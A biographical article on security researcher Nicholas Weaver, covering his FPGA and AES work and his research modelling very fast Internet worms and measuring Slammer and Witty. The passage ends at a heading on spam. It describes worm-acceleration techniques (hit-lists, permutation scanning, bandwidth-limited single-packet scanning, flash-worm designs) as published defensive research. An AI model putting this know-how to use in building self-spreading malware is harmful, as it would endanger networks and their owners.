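# Nicholas Weaver: Internet worm researcher, ICSI scientist and security commentator

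## Education, research posts and teaching

Nicholas Weaver is a computer security researcher who trained at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), also in Berkeley, since 2003. He helped found the study of very fast Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without anyone's help. Later he measured real attacks, taught computer security to Berkeley students, and became a public commentator on surveillance, cryptocurrency and software security.

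Weaver received a BA in astrophysics and computer science in 1995 and a PhD in computer science in 2003, both from Berkeley. These dates appear in *Interview with Nick Weaver* (Farrow, 2016) and in two speaker biographies, USENIX's *Nicholas Weaver* (2016) and an undated one from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation. All three are worded so similarly that Weaver probably wrote the original, which would make them a single source. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which Weaver co-wrote, is a better check. Published in the summer of 2003, it lists the same BA and describes him as still completing his PhD.

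### Programmable chips and the AES contest

Weaver's dissertation was about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), not worms. An FPGA is a chip containing a grid of small logic blocks with wires and switches between them. It has no fixed function when it leaves the factory. An engineer loads a configuration that sets what each block computes and which wires connect, and can later load a different one.

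Moore and colleagues described the core of Weaver's dissertation as a new FPGA architecture with fast routing, pipelined interconnect and fixed-frequency operation. *The SFRA* (Weaver, Hauser and Wawrzynek, 2004) presents a design with the same three features. Every signal in a digital chip must arrive before the next clock tick, so the longest signal path in the design loaded onto an ordinary FPGA limits the speed of the whole chip, and each design runs at its own speed. This is awkward when the FPGA is one computing part of a larger machine, where a single high clock rate would work better. To fix this, the SFRA uses pipelining, which places storage elements along the wires. A signal on a long path then takes several ticks without slowing the clock, and new data can still enter at every tick.

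Traditional FPGA wiring makes this difficult. Weaver and his co-authors removed some of the switches where the wires cross, which kept every connection possible but left fewer ways to make it. With fewer choices to search, software could find routes in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the design. Their tools also inserted the extra storage elements automatically. In a small test of four benchmark designs, the SFRA had higher throughput than the Xilinx Virtex, a commercial FPGA with which it was largely compatible, and its throughput per unit of chip area was competitive. The routing and timing software ran ten to a hundred times faster than Xilinx's.

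His first contact with security was through encryption. While he worked on his dissertation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was running a public contest for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST wanted a block cipher, which scrambles data in fixed-size pieces, here 128 bits, using a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It announced fifteen candidates from twelve countries in August 1998 and cut them to five a year later: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

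Weaver told Farrow that he took part in the AES competition by evaluating how easily the five finalists would map to high-performance hardware. Weaver and Wawrzynek (2000) published that work for FPGAs, a kind of chip he already knew, in *A Comparison of the AES Candidates Amenability to FPGA Implementation*. NIST picked Rijndael, and its final report confirmed the importance of hardware efficiency, according to *Fast implementation and fair comparison of the final candidates*, another FPGA study of the same five ciphers. Weaver's contribution to this security project was hardware engineering, as he studied how well the ciphers fit on a chip rather than whether anyone could break them.

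### Code Red and the turn to worms

When Farrow asked how someone with an FPGA dissertation had ended up in network security, Weaver mentioned AES but credited Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001. He recalled that people around the world were amazed that a worm could spread in 13 hours. He and a friend, Michael Constant, thought, "We're computer people, we should be able to do it faster than that." They began to sketch how, which led to the "Warhol worm", Weaver's name for a worm that could infect nearly every vulnerable machine in about 15 minutes.

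He told this story fifteen years after the event, and nobody else has given a version of it. Its number is consistent with published estimates, though. Moore and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. At that rate, a worm starting from one machine needs about eighteen and a half doublings, or a little over eleven hours, to reach 359,000 machines, and growth slows towards the end as the worm keeps running into machines it has already infected. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gave roughly 12 hours. The story's date also fits the publication record, since *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), which presented the fast-worm idea to other researchers, lists him as a co-author with a Berkeley address.

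Three terms from this work recur below. The first is "worm". Weaver and colleagues distinguished worms from viruses, which infect files that would otherwise stay where they are and so need a user's action to spread. They admitted that the line is blurry, and their taxonomy includes email programs such as Melissa, which relied on the recipient being persuaded to open an attachment. In the narrower sense used here, a worm needs no user action. It exploits a flaw in a service that is always on, such as a web server, and starts running as soon as it arrives.

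A vulnerable host is a computer on the network with the flaw that a given worm exploits. A computer running the affected program may not be vulnerable, because its owner may have installed the fix. Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software, and infected about 360,000 of the estimated 10 million machines running it. Weaver and colleagues thought these may have been essentially all the vulnerable IIS machines open to the public Internet, in which case the worm stopped growing because it had no more machines to infect.

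Scanning means trying network addresses to find vulnerable hosts. A worm can work through a block of addresses in order or pick them at random. Internet addresses of the time were 32-bit numbers, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, so a random try had roughly one chance in 12,000 of reaching one of Code Red's 360,000 victims. The worm still spreads because each new victim starts scanning too, and it spreads faster when there are more vulnerable hosts to find. Ordinary computers do not contact thousands of unfamiliar addresses in a row, so a defender who watches for that behaviour can detect scanning worms as a class, including new ones.

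Weaver worked at Silicon Defense, a company that sold a defence of this kind, though his later biographies omit the job. Stuart Staniford, the first author of the 2002 paper, had founded the firm and was its president. Its CounterMalice product detected the anomalies that scanning produces and responded by restricting traffic. In the summer of 2003 Weaver listed both Silicon Defense and Berkeley as his affiliations. By October 2003 he listed only Berkeley, and noted in a footnote that he had done part of the work on the taxonomy as a Silicon Defense employee. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, partly funded the taxonomy.

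### ICSI and its partners

Weaver joined ICSI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2003. ICSI is an independent non-profit, founded in 1988, whose researchers work on speech, language and computer vision as well as networks. It is affiliated with UC Berkeley, and several of its researchers hold faculty posts there, but it is not a department of the university. The IEEE Computer Society, introducing Weaver as a podcast guest in August 2018, wrote that ICSI hired him as a senior staff researcher the year after he joined, which would be 2004. Of the two biographies from 2016, the USENIX one gives only the year he joined, and the one printed with Farrow's interview lists him as "staff researcher" without dating the promotion. The order of the posts is not in doubt, but the 2004 date rests on a single source.

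The networking and security group had a link to a large real network through Vern Paxson, who joined ICSI in 1999 and was also on the staff of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a nearby government research laboratory. Weaver never worked at the laboratory, but he told Farrow that he or someone else would design an analysis and Paxson would run it on the laboratory's traffic. When the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software became public, the researchers used the laboratory's recorded traffic to check that nobody had exploited it there beforehand. Few academics can study a working institution's past traffic in this way, and Weaver depended on Paxson's job at the laboratory to do so.

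The partnership with UC San Diego began hurriedly in January 2003, when researchers from both places analysed the Slammer worm together. Stefan Savage of the university worked on the analysis with David Moore and Colleen Shannon of the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), a network measurement group in San Diego. The partnership lasted for years, and CESR, a security research centre at UC San Diego, lists among its papers a February 2016 study of Bitcoin "stress testing" that Weaver co-authored. An undated biography from the California radio station KCRW, *Nicholas Weaver*, calls him a researcher at ICSI and UC San Diego. None of his other biographies lists a San Diego post, so KCRW most likely mistook the collaboration for a job.

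The group's best-known tool was the Bro network monitor. Weaver described himself as mostly a user who "happens to work down the hall from the developers". He did contribute to research on making Bro faster with special hardware and by splitting its work among processors, which was about as close as his ICSI work came to his earlier subject, FPGAs. The security researchers also helped the system administrators handle break-ins at the institute. Weaver told Farrow that he has a "blanket refusal" to get a security clearance, which ruled out a career in government intelligence.

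### Teaching at Berkeley

Weaver taught CS 161, Computer Security, at Berkeley. In autumn 2016 he shared the course with Raluca Ada Popa, a Berkeley professor. Their *Computer Science 161* (Popa and Weaver, 2016) opened by defining security as enforcing a desired property in the presence of an attacker. The IEEE Computer Society indicated that he was still teaching at Berkeley in August 2018. According to UC Berkeley's *CS 161* (2019) and *CS 161* (2022), he was the sole instructor in autumn 2019 and again in spring 2022. He probably taught the course in other terms too. Peyrin Kao calls him a "frequent 161 instructor" in UC Berkeley's *Introduction and Security Principles*, lecture slides that seem to date from 2021.

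Most of the 2019 syllabus is what any such course would have: flaws in how programs handle memory, encryption, attacks on websites, attacks on networks. Towards the end his own interests take over. The class on network spying had one reading that defended bulk surveillance because it works and another that held it in contempt because it is too easy. A class on Internet censorship came next, and the same week ended with one on nuclear weapons. The 2003 worm taxonomy was among the last readings. (Power outages cancelled three of the October lectures.)

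By 2022 the course devoted one lecture to Bitcoin and another to worms, the anonymity network Tor and online abuse. Lea Kissner, who had helped the Slammer team understand the worm's faulty random-number generator in 2003, gave a guest lecture on incident response. Weaver's closing lecture covered the Boeing 737 MAX and, again, nuclear weapons.

The course also has a free textbook, *Computer Security*, by Wagner, Weaver and colleagues. It covers memory safety, cryptography, web security and network security, and they were still revising it in autumn 2021. David Wagner, the first author, is a Berkeley professor who had helped with the same random-number generator. Kao, another co-author, went on to a master's degree in 2021–22 with a focus on computer science education, and UC Berkeley (2022) names Weaver and Dan Garcia as his advisors. The Federalist Society's biography gives Weaver's title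 through these years as lecturer. His research post remained at ICSI.

### UC Davis, Skerry Technologies and present posts

At some point Weaver started Skerry Technologies, which makes cheap drones that fly themselves. Lawfare's *Nicholas Weaver*, an undated biography on a national security law site for which he writes, lists him as a senior staff researcher at ICSI and as Skerry's "Chief Mad Scientist/CEO/Janitor". SC World's *Nicholas Weaver* calls Skerry a one-man startup. The firm existed by the autumn of 2023 or soon after. *Rise of the Slaughterbots*, an episode of the podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons about drones that fly and perhaps kill without a pilot, introduced him as Skerry's chief mad scientist and linked to a newspaper report from 1 September 2023.

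SC World, a security trade publication, also lists him as a lecturer at UC Davis and a researcher at ICSI, but does not mention Berkeley. He was still teaching CS 161 there in spring 2022, so the Davis job most likely came later, though the sources don't give a starting date or name a course.

The best available description of his present work is that he is a lecturer at Davis, a researcher at ICSI and the sole employee of Skerry. The description is undated, and he may have left any of these posts since. In the SC World biography, he sums up his approach to systems and security as "bang on it widda stick" and says he prefers problems that are digital ("no noise"), can be explained ("no AI") and usually have an opponent.

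## Models of how fast a worm could spread

Within a month of sketching the idea with Constant after Code Red, Weaver put a note about the Warhol worm on his Berkeley web page. Boing Boing quoted its calculations in *The Warhol Worm* on 12 August 2001. If a million machines were vulnerable, about one random address in 4,000 would belong to one of them. Copies of the worm making a combined 1.2 million scans a second would find 300 new victims every second. Weaver expected the worm to have infected 30,000 machines by the second minute and more than 70,000 after the third.

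He also ran simulations. In one, which Science News reported that month, the worm started with a list of 10,000 likely targets, each infected computer scanned 100 addresses a second, and each infection took one second. The worm reached a million computers in as little as eight minutes. Code Red took about 13 hours to infect roughly a third as many. Stuart Staniford had already posted an equation for how a worm grows, which is needed to explain the difference.

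### The growth equation

Staniford wrote *Code-Red* (2001) in the small hours of 20 July, the night after the outbreak, and warned readers that it was "late night, hasty math". The 2002 paper repeats his derivation almost word for word, so this part of the joint work is his and not Weaver's. It uses five symbols:

- N is the number of vulnerable hosts that the worm can reach from the Internet.
- K is the compromise rate, the number of further hosts that one infected host can infect per hour at the start of the outbreak.
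- a is the proportion of vulnerable hosts that already have the worm.
- t is the time in hours.
- T is the time at which a reaches one half. It places the curve on the clock.

At any moment N a hosts have the worm. Each of them could infect K others an hour if every vulnerable host were still clean, but only a proportion 1 − a of them are, so it infects K(1 − a). The number of new infections in a short time dt is therefore

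N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

Dividing by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

and the solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

This is the logistic equation, long used in the study of epidemics. Growth is exponential while a is small, is fastest when a is one half, and slows as a approaches 1.

Staniford had to make several simplifying assumptions. He held N fixed, assuming that nobody patches, adds or switches off a machine during the outbreak. He gave every infected host the same K, whatever its processor, connection or location. Each host picks its targets completely at random and, once infected, stays infected. Infecting the same machine again has no effect. He also left out any spread inside private networks behind firewalls.

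In the equation, as Staniford and colleagues remarked, the speed depends only on K and not on the number of machines, but for a worm that scans at random, K itself depends on N. It equals the number of scans per hour multiplied by the chance that a scan finds a vulnerable host, which is N divided by 4.3 billion. Ten scans a second and 300,000 vulnerable hosts give a K of about 2.5, and Staniford and colleagues got 2.6 when they simulated a worm with those settings. A worm can therefore spread faster either by scanning faster or by exploiting a more common flaw.

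### Fitting Code Red

Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service had counted the scans that reached his site on 19 July. The hourly count rose from 16,819 in the morning to 295,348 three hours later, and levelled off at a little over 510,000. Staniford adjusted his curve by hand until it fit these counts, and got K = 1.8. At that rate the number of infected hosts doubles every 23 minutes in the early stages.

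Other data agreed with the fit, which was weak evidence on its own because it was made by hand to one site's data. Later the same day, Staniford reported that figures from three sites were consistent with about 1.8. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) used recordings from networks in San Diego and at the Berkeley laboratory and found that Staniford's model fitted reasonably well. The model departed from their data near the top of the curve, partly because the worm was programmed to stop at midnight and partly because people were repairing or isolating infected machines, which violates one of the model's assumptions.

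The security firm eEye had taken apart the version of Code Red that appeared on 13 July and found that every copy tried the same sequence of addresses. Such a worm spreads linearly, because each new copy tries addresses that earlier copies have already tried. Staniford used the model to argue that this version could not have caused the surge on 19 July, so somebody must have released one with a working random-number generator. Analysts who took apart the new worm confirmed this.

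Code Red began spreading again on 1 August. That morning Staniford estimated its rate of spread, K, at about 0.75 from the early data. By evening, when the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable hosts, his *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001) put K at 0.7. The code had not changed since July, when K was about 1.8, so the lower rate pointed to fewer vulnerable hosts, a little under 40% of July's number. The 2002 paper concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines in eleven days. The ratio of the two rates suggests about 60%, or 56% using 1.6, the low end of the range Staniford had also given for July.

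### What a head start is worth

Rearranging the solution gives the time a worm needs to get from any starting proportion a to half of the vulnerable hosts:

time = ln((1 − a)/a) / K

With K = 1.8 and 360,000 vulnerable hosts, roughly Code Red's figures, a worm that starts from one infected host needs 7.1 hours to infect half of them, because (1 − a)/a is 359,999 and its natural logarithm is 12.8. A worm that starts from 10,000 hosts needs about 2 hours, because (1 − a)/a is 35 and the logarithm is 3.6. The first 10,000 infections are less than 3% of the total but take about five of the seven hours.

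The real outbreak kept close to this timetable. Moore and Shannon dated its start to around 10:00 UTC, and the midpoint of the curve fitted to Eichmann's data falls just before 17:00. (The 37-minute doubling time from Moore, Paxson and colleagues corresponds to a K of only 1.1, and the timing in July fits 1.8 better.)

A hit-list removes the slow start of a worm's spread. In the 2002 paper, the attacker collects a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets before releasing the worm, and each new copy receives half of the remaining list. Even if only 10% to 20% of the listed machines are vulnerable, the worm gets through the list in seconds and begins its random scanning from thousands of hosts.

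The end of the curve is also slow. With K = 1.8, the worm takes another five hours to go from half of the vulnerable hosts to 99.99%, because most of the vulnerable machines that a scan finds are already infected. Permutation scanning shortens this part. All copies follow the same shuffled order of addresses, each from a different starting point. A copy that finds an infected machine jumps elsewhere in the order, since another copy has already scanned ahead from there. A copy that keeps finding only infected machines stops.

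In the paper's simulations with 300,000 vulnerable hosts, a worm making 100 scans a second reached 99.99% of them in under an hour. Adding a 10,000-entry hit-list and permutation scanning cut the time to roughly 15 minutes. The growth equation gives 52 minutes for the plain fast scanner and about 30 minutes for one that starts with 10,000 infected hosts, so the head start saves roughly 22 minutes and permutation scanning about 15 more. In slides from April 2002, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver gave an even shorter time of five minutes to infect 99% of a million vulnerable hosts. With more than three times as many targets, K is more than three times as high.

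The simulator's curve completely overlapped the equation's, which is good evidence that the simulator was programmed correctly. The match does less to show how a worm would spread on the Internet, because the simulator let every address reach every other and left out congestion.

### Flash worms and contagion

Staniford answered Weaver's note within days, announcing *Flash Worms* on 16 August 2001. He credited Weaver's "excellent analysis" and proposed a variant that could infect all vulnerable servers in under thirty seconds. According to Granneman's *An overview of Flash Worms*, Staniford wrote the underlying note with Gary Grim and Roelof Jonkman. It became one of the main parts of the 2002 paper, along with Staniford's equation and Weaver's Warhol worm. Much of the paper's attack data came from the Berkeley laboratory where Paxson worked. The contagion worm and the Center for Disease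 Control proposal appeared under the names of Staniford, Paxson and Weaver.

A flash worm carries a list of every likely target, so it hardly has to search, and the logistic curve no longer describes its spread. The paper's example used a flaw affecting 3 million web servers. The first copy divides the list into ten parts and infects one machine in each. Those ten machines do the same with their parts, and seven generations are enough to cover all 3 million. At about three seconds a generation, the spread takes a little over 20 seconds.

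Contagion worms give up speed for concealment. Such a worm waits for ordinary traffic and infects any vulnerable machine its host communicates with, so a defence that looks for scanning can't detect it. The paper's main example was KaZaA, a file-sharing program whose users connected directly to one another. According to traffic records for November 2001, 5,800 machines at a large university exchanged KaZaA data with about 9 million outside addresses that month. If a worm had started on all 5,800 and could infect every machine they contacted, it would have infected about 9 million hosts within a month.

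In the abstract, this becomes "upwards of" 10 million. The estimate is rough, as the authors partly acknowledged. An address is not always a separate computer, and a single flaw would have to work on nearly all the machines. However, the calculation leaves out infections passed on by the outside machines, which would have made the spread faster and wider. The authors did not know how many people used KaZaA and gave no growth curve for this worm like the one for Code Red.

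### Objections and answers

Jay Dyson thought 15 minutes was far too short a time for the Warhol worm to spread. His reply, *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?* (2001), circulated on security mailing lists on 17 August and listed six things that would slow a real worm. Many addresses have no live computer behind them, and some live computers don't answer, so a scanner loses time waiting for connections to fail. Firewalls protect some machines, and others are old and slow. Some are honeypots, decoys that let a worm in but not out. Worm authors make programming mistakes. A worm spreading that fast would also saturate the first networks it reached, which would slow it down. Dyson expected these factors together to lengthen the time at least tenfold, to two and a half hours or more.

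Dead addresses slow a worm in two ways. They waste scans, which the model already takes into account, because K counts only successful infections and is based on the odds of hitting a vulnerable host among all 4.3 billion addresses, live or dead. They also keep the worm waiting, and Dyson had a point about this with Code Red. Each copy ran 99 scanning threads, parallel tasks that each tried one address at a time. A K of 1.8 with 360,000 vulnerable hosts implies that the 99 threads together made only about six scans a second. Each thread therefore took some 16 seconds per address, presumably spent mostly on waiting.

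A worm can avoid this wait by keeping many requests open at once and scanning as fast as its connection allows, according to the 2002 paper. In their 2003 taxonomy, Weaver and colleagues explicitly distinguished scanners like Code Red's, which are limited by the delay in getting replies, from "bandwidth-limited" scanners, which send as fast as the network allows. They estimated that Code Red could have finished spreading in less than 15 minutes with a bandwidth-limited scanner. Slammer, in January 2003, was the first big test of that claim.

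Later measurements also weakened the objection about slow machines. Most computers infected by the Witty worm sent data at between 96 and 512 kilobits a second. Even the lower figure is enough to send about 300 probes a second of the 40-byte size described in the 2002 paper, three times the rate in the Warhol simulation.

In *Re: Flash Worms* (2001), Michal Zalewski objected that the Internet was too varied and unreliable for such estimates, and doubted that any worm in the next two years would saturate in less than 10 to 20 hours. Staniford replied that the thirty-second estimate covered only hosts that were connected, vulnerable and open to attack from the Internet. This is a fair answer for a flash worm, but firewalls slow a scanning worm because hiding hosts lowers the chance of a hit and therefore lowers K. Code Red's measured K already included that effect, but the simulations used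 an assumed number of reachable vulnerable hosts.

The later papers offer less of an answer to Dyson's point about mistakes. The first Code Red spread slowly because of a bug, and Weaver and colleagues agreed that a worm with a bug in its spreading code usually fails. The models estimate how fast a competently written worm could spread, not how likely anyone was to write one. Honeypots got little attention, though the 2002 paper did consider machines that falsely answer as if infected, and concluded that they would give almost no protection unless there were very many of them.

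Congestion was the hardest objection to settle. In *Flash Worms and congestion* (2001), Staniford conceded that nobody could reliably simulate how the Internet responds to a given load. He roughly calculated that a flash worm would need 24 gigabits a second in its last generation, but argued that by then most copies would be travelling inside local networks rather than across the Internet's main links. He thought the idea had "taken a few dents" and survived. Congestion remained a problem for scanning worms, which send far more wasted traffic. The 2003 taxonomy still listed the capacity of routers at the edge of networks among the limits on the speed of scanning worms.

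### From thirty seconds to half a second

The taxonomy sorted worms by how they find targets, how they travel, what activates them, what they do besides spreading, and who might release them. Random scanning, which the logistic model describes, was one of five ways of finding targets. The others were lists made in advance (hit-lists), lists held on outside servers, information stored on the victim's machine, and waiting for a target to make contact. A defence that blocked one of these methods could stop every worm that relied on it. As of October 2003, Weaver and his colleagues had not detected a worm that used a hit-list.

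A year later, the same researchers used better data to revise their earlier estimate of thirty seconds for a flash worm. "We grossly over-estimated," they wrote in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004). In their simulation, a flash worm infected 95% of a million vulnerable hosts in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds.

Most of the gain came from a different design. The 2001 worm was 5 kilobytes long and spread over seven generations, with speeds based on a home connection. Slammer, which came later, fit into a single packet of 404 bytes. The new design needed only two generations. One very well-connected machine would infect 9,260 others, and each of these would infect 107 more. A packet took about a tenth of a second on average to cross the Internet, so two crossings would take about 200 milliseconds, and sending all the copies would take most of the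 remaining time. For services that must set up a connection before accepting data, the time to reach 95% rose to 1.3 seconds.

The paper's simulation drew packet delays from 182 million measured round trips instead of using one average delay for every packet. It took the second generation's sending speeds from the fastest 5% of Witty's victims, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. The paper also had a better answer on congestion, because the worm would need only about 10 gigabits a second in total, compared with Slammer's peak of 165.

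The 510-millisecond figure depends on an accurate list of targets. Networks change constantly, and a listed machine that turns out not to be vulnerable can't pass the worm to the machines it was supposed to infect. Speed also makes the worm easier to detect, because proposed defences watched for machines that suddenly contact many others. A worm built to avoid those defences would have to spread more slowly, through more generations. Nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild by then, so the figure is a calculated best case for the attacker.

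### A Center for Disease Control for the Internet

If a worm can finish spreading in minutes, people cannot organise a response in time. In 2001, people identified new worms mostly through a few mailing lists, as Staniford did with Code Red, and this took hours. The 2002 paper proposed a national or international body modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It would identify outbreaks, analyse worms quickly, help fight infections, watch for new routes of attack, develop detectors for them, and promote software that is harder to exploit.

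For the fastest worms, the first job would need automatic sensors, possibly inside the Internet's main links, and other devices that could block traffic. Weaver and his co-authors saw that this raised serious questions of privacy, control and liability for damage, and that no existing institution had the authority to do it. They expected the center to publish only some of its information, because attackers could read it too. In their April 2002 slides they wrote, "The CDC sounds hopelessly hard," then asked what the alternative was for a country that took cyberwarfare seriously and wanted an open Internet.

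In January 2004 the security researcher Dan Geer endorsed the proposal in a conference speech, and Fisher (2004), in *Security Maven Calls for Internet 'Disease Control' Agency*, traced the idea to the 2002 paper. That September the US National Science Foundation gave UC San Diego and ICSI $6.2 million over five years for a Center for Internet Epidemiology and Defenses. Weaver was one of its co-principal investigators, according to UCSD Jacobs School of Engineering's *California Scientists Wage Joint War on Internet Plagues* (2004). The center planned to do several of the jobs on the 2002 list, including monitoring attacks across millions of addresses and building automatic defences. However, it was a research project with no public authority to run defences across the Internet. The center, later called CCIED, ended in 2012.

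There is no national body of the kind the three authors wanted. *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, still calls for national institutions to collect security data and coordinate responses. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) compares cybersecurity with the American public health system and concludes that cybersecurity "has no equivalent infrastructure".

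## Measurements of real attacks

The models of 2001 and 2002 could not predict what attackers would actually do, a weakness common in security research. The UC San Diego thesis *Spam Value Chain* argues that researchers often study a hypothetical adversary and so fall behind the real ones. From January 2003, Weaver and his colleagues had fast worms to measure, and they later measured spam and state censorship. He worked on all four studies below as part of a team, and the author lists don't show who did what.

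### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which Microsoft had already released a fix. The worm contained no code meant to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks and affected airline flights, Bank of America cash machines and an emergency call centre in Washington state. Six days later, Weaver (2003) announced the joint team's preliminary results on the Bugtraq security mailing list in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*.

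The team gathered its data with network telescopes, which are ranges of Internet addresses, ideally unused, where researchers record everything that arrives. Nobody has a normal reason to contact an unused address, so most of the traffic comes from scans and attacks. A worm that picks addresses at random will hit a telescope in proportion to the telescope's size, so researchers can use the recorded traffic to estimate the worm's activity across the whole Internet. The telescopes used for Slammer covered one address in 16,384, or about 260,000 in all. The best early record came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet until the recording failed after two minutes and 40 seconds.

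Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were together making more than 55 million scans a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected over 90% of the vulnerable hosts.

The team calculated that last figure because it could not count the victims. Mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator confined each copy to part of the address space, so many copies never reached a telescope. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treated this as a minimum. They estimated the infected share from the scanning rate, reasoning that the worm would cover over 90% of the Internet in a little more than ten minutes. This looks cautious, because 55 million random tries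 a second would cover 90% of 4.3 billion addresses in about three minutes.

The report's compromise rate of 7 new infections per minute seems to be wrong, because it doesn't match the 8.5-second doubling time that the report treats as equivalent. Under the growth equation, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by K, so a K of 7 per minute would mean doubling every 5.9 seconds, and doubling every 8.5 seconds requires a K of about 4.9 per minute. The doubling time is probably the better figure, because each copy averaged about 4,000 scans a second early on, which with 75,000 vulnerable hosts gives a K of 4.2 per minute. Even the lower values are well over a hundred times Code Red's 1.8 per hour.

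### Was Slammer a Warhol worm?

Slammer, often cited as proof of the Warhol prediction, confirmed the predicted speed but used a different method. Weaver told Farrow that it used "a much simpler scheme than the one I proposed". The Warhol design combined a hit-list with permutation scanning, while Slammer used neither and picked addresses at random. Its early growth matched the logistic curve, with "no sign of hitlisting or other acceleration", according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of conference slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues.

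Slammer did not need hit-list or permutation scanning because the whole worm fit in one packet, which could infect a machine without a prior exchange of messages. Unlike Code Red, it did not wait for replies, and the fastest copy the team observed made 26,000 scans a second. The outbreak therefore supported the 2002 paper's growth equation and its warning about scanners limited only by bandwidth. It did not test hit-list or permutation scanning, but it suggested that an attacker who finds a flaw exploitable with a single packet hardly needs them.

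Dyson had predicted that a fast worm would be slowed by its own traffic, and he was partly right. After about 40 seconds, Slammer began to spread more slowly than the model predicted, because its copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed completely. But this delayed the worm by minutes rather than the hours Dyson had expected, and the Internet's main links mostly kept working.

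Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. Moore and colleagues noted in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that this cleared the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. This was good evidence for the 2002 paper's claim that only automatic defences could act in time.

Telescopes would be much less useful against the other worms in that paper, because a flash worm would send almost no traffic to unused addresses and a contagion worm would send none. Even with Slammer, the team could not tell when a given machine was infected, and nobody found the machine that released the worm.

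### Reconstructing Witty

The researchers learned much more from Witty, the next big single-packet worm. It appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, one day after the flaw it exploited was announced. The flaw was in security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), so the worm hit machines whose owners had tried to protect them. It infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes and slowly overwrote their disks. For *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (2005), Kumar, Paxson and Weaver used recordings from two network telescopes, each covering 1/256 of all addresses.

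Their method relied on the worm's random-number generator, which computed each 32-bit number from the one before:

next X = (214,013 × X + 2,531,011) mod 2^32

Anyone who knows one number in such a series can compute all the others, forwards or backwards. Witty's packets contained only the top halves of numbers. The worm built the target address from the top halves of two successive numbers and took the port, another field in the packet, from the top half of a third. The missing half of the first number has only 65,536 possible values, so the researchers tried them all. For each value, they ran the generator two steps forward and compared the results with the packet, and each packet matched exactly one value.

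From a single captured packet, the researchers could therefore work out the state of the sending machine's generator. They could then work out how many packets the machine had sent between any two that the telescope caught, and so how fast its connection was. They could also tell when a machine had last started up, because Witty periodically reseeded its generator with the number of milliseconds since the computer had booted. Weaver told eWeek, in *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm*, that the success had surprised the researchers.

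The reconstruction also exposed errors in the telescopes' measurements. About 30% of the packets from even the best-connected victims seemed to go missing because the worm had filled the San Diego telescope's own connection. Multiplying that telescope's count by 256 would have underestimated the worm. The team also compared the two telescopes' estimates of how much traffic got through from 900 Internet domains. After correcting for the known losses, they found that the estimates agreed to within 5% for only 29 domains. A telescope's measurements of a large outbreak depend on its location in the network.

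The Witty worm could never generate about 10% of all Internet addresses, because its author had used only the top half of each random number. Programmers are usually advised to do this to get good randomness, but it is wrong for a program that needs to reach every address. In a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (Schneier, 2005), Weaver blamed the bug on the worm's author knowing "TOO much" about random numbers.

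One source never followed the generator's sequence. It sent valid Witty packets, all the same size, only to addresses whose second half repeated the first. Kumar and his co-authors concluded that this was Patient Zero, the machine the attacker had used to launch the worm. They gave its address, which belonged to a European Internet provider, to law enforcement.

Their best-known finding is less certain. Of 135 infected machines at one US military installation, 110 appeared at the telescope within ten seconds, far too soon for random scanning to have found them one by one. Shannon and Moore had earlier concluded, in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, that the attacker either had these machines on a hit-list or already controlled them. Kumar and colleagues showed that the machines were running the ordinary worm, and concluded that the attacker had used a hit-list. They speculated that the attacker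 was an ISS insider who knew which customers had the product. One of Schneier's readers objected that a few minutes of scanning could have produced such a list.

Errata Security (2014), a security firm, offered a different explanation on its blog. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that read all the traffic on a network link, so a packet sent to any address behind the link could infect them. A sensor watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a randomly addressed packet as a computer with one address. The base monitored the rest of the Army's networks, and sensors across the country used its addresses.

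The blog supported this with evidence from leftover bytes in the worm's packets. The launch program sent short packets, and each newly infected machine padded its own packets to at least 768 bytes with whatever was in its memory. Every later copy inherited that padding. A hit-list of a hundred machines should have produced about a hundred different versions of the padding, but the recordings contained only two.

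Kumar and his co-authors had considered the sensor explanation but rejected it, because many of the machines began scanning before any worm packet had reached their own block of 65,536 addresses. But if the sensors were watching other Army networks, when packets reached their own block is irrelevant. The padding is stronger evidence, and anyone with a full recording of the packets can check it. If it holds up, Witty probably did not start from a hit-list or target the Army, and the insider theory loses its main support. The work on the random-number generator is unaffected.

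### Following the money in spam

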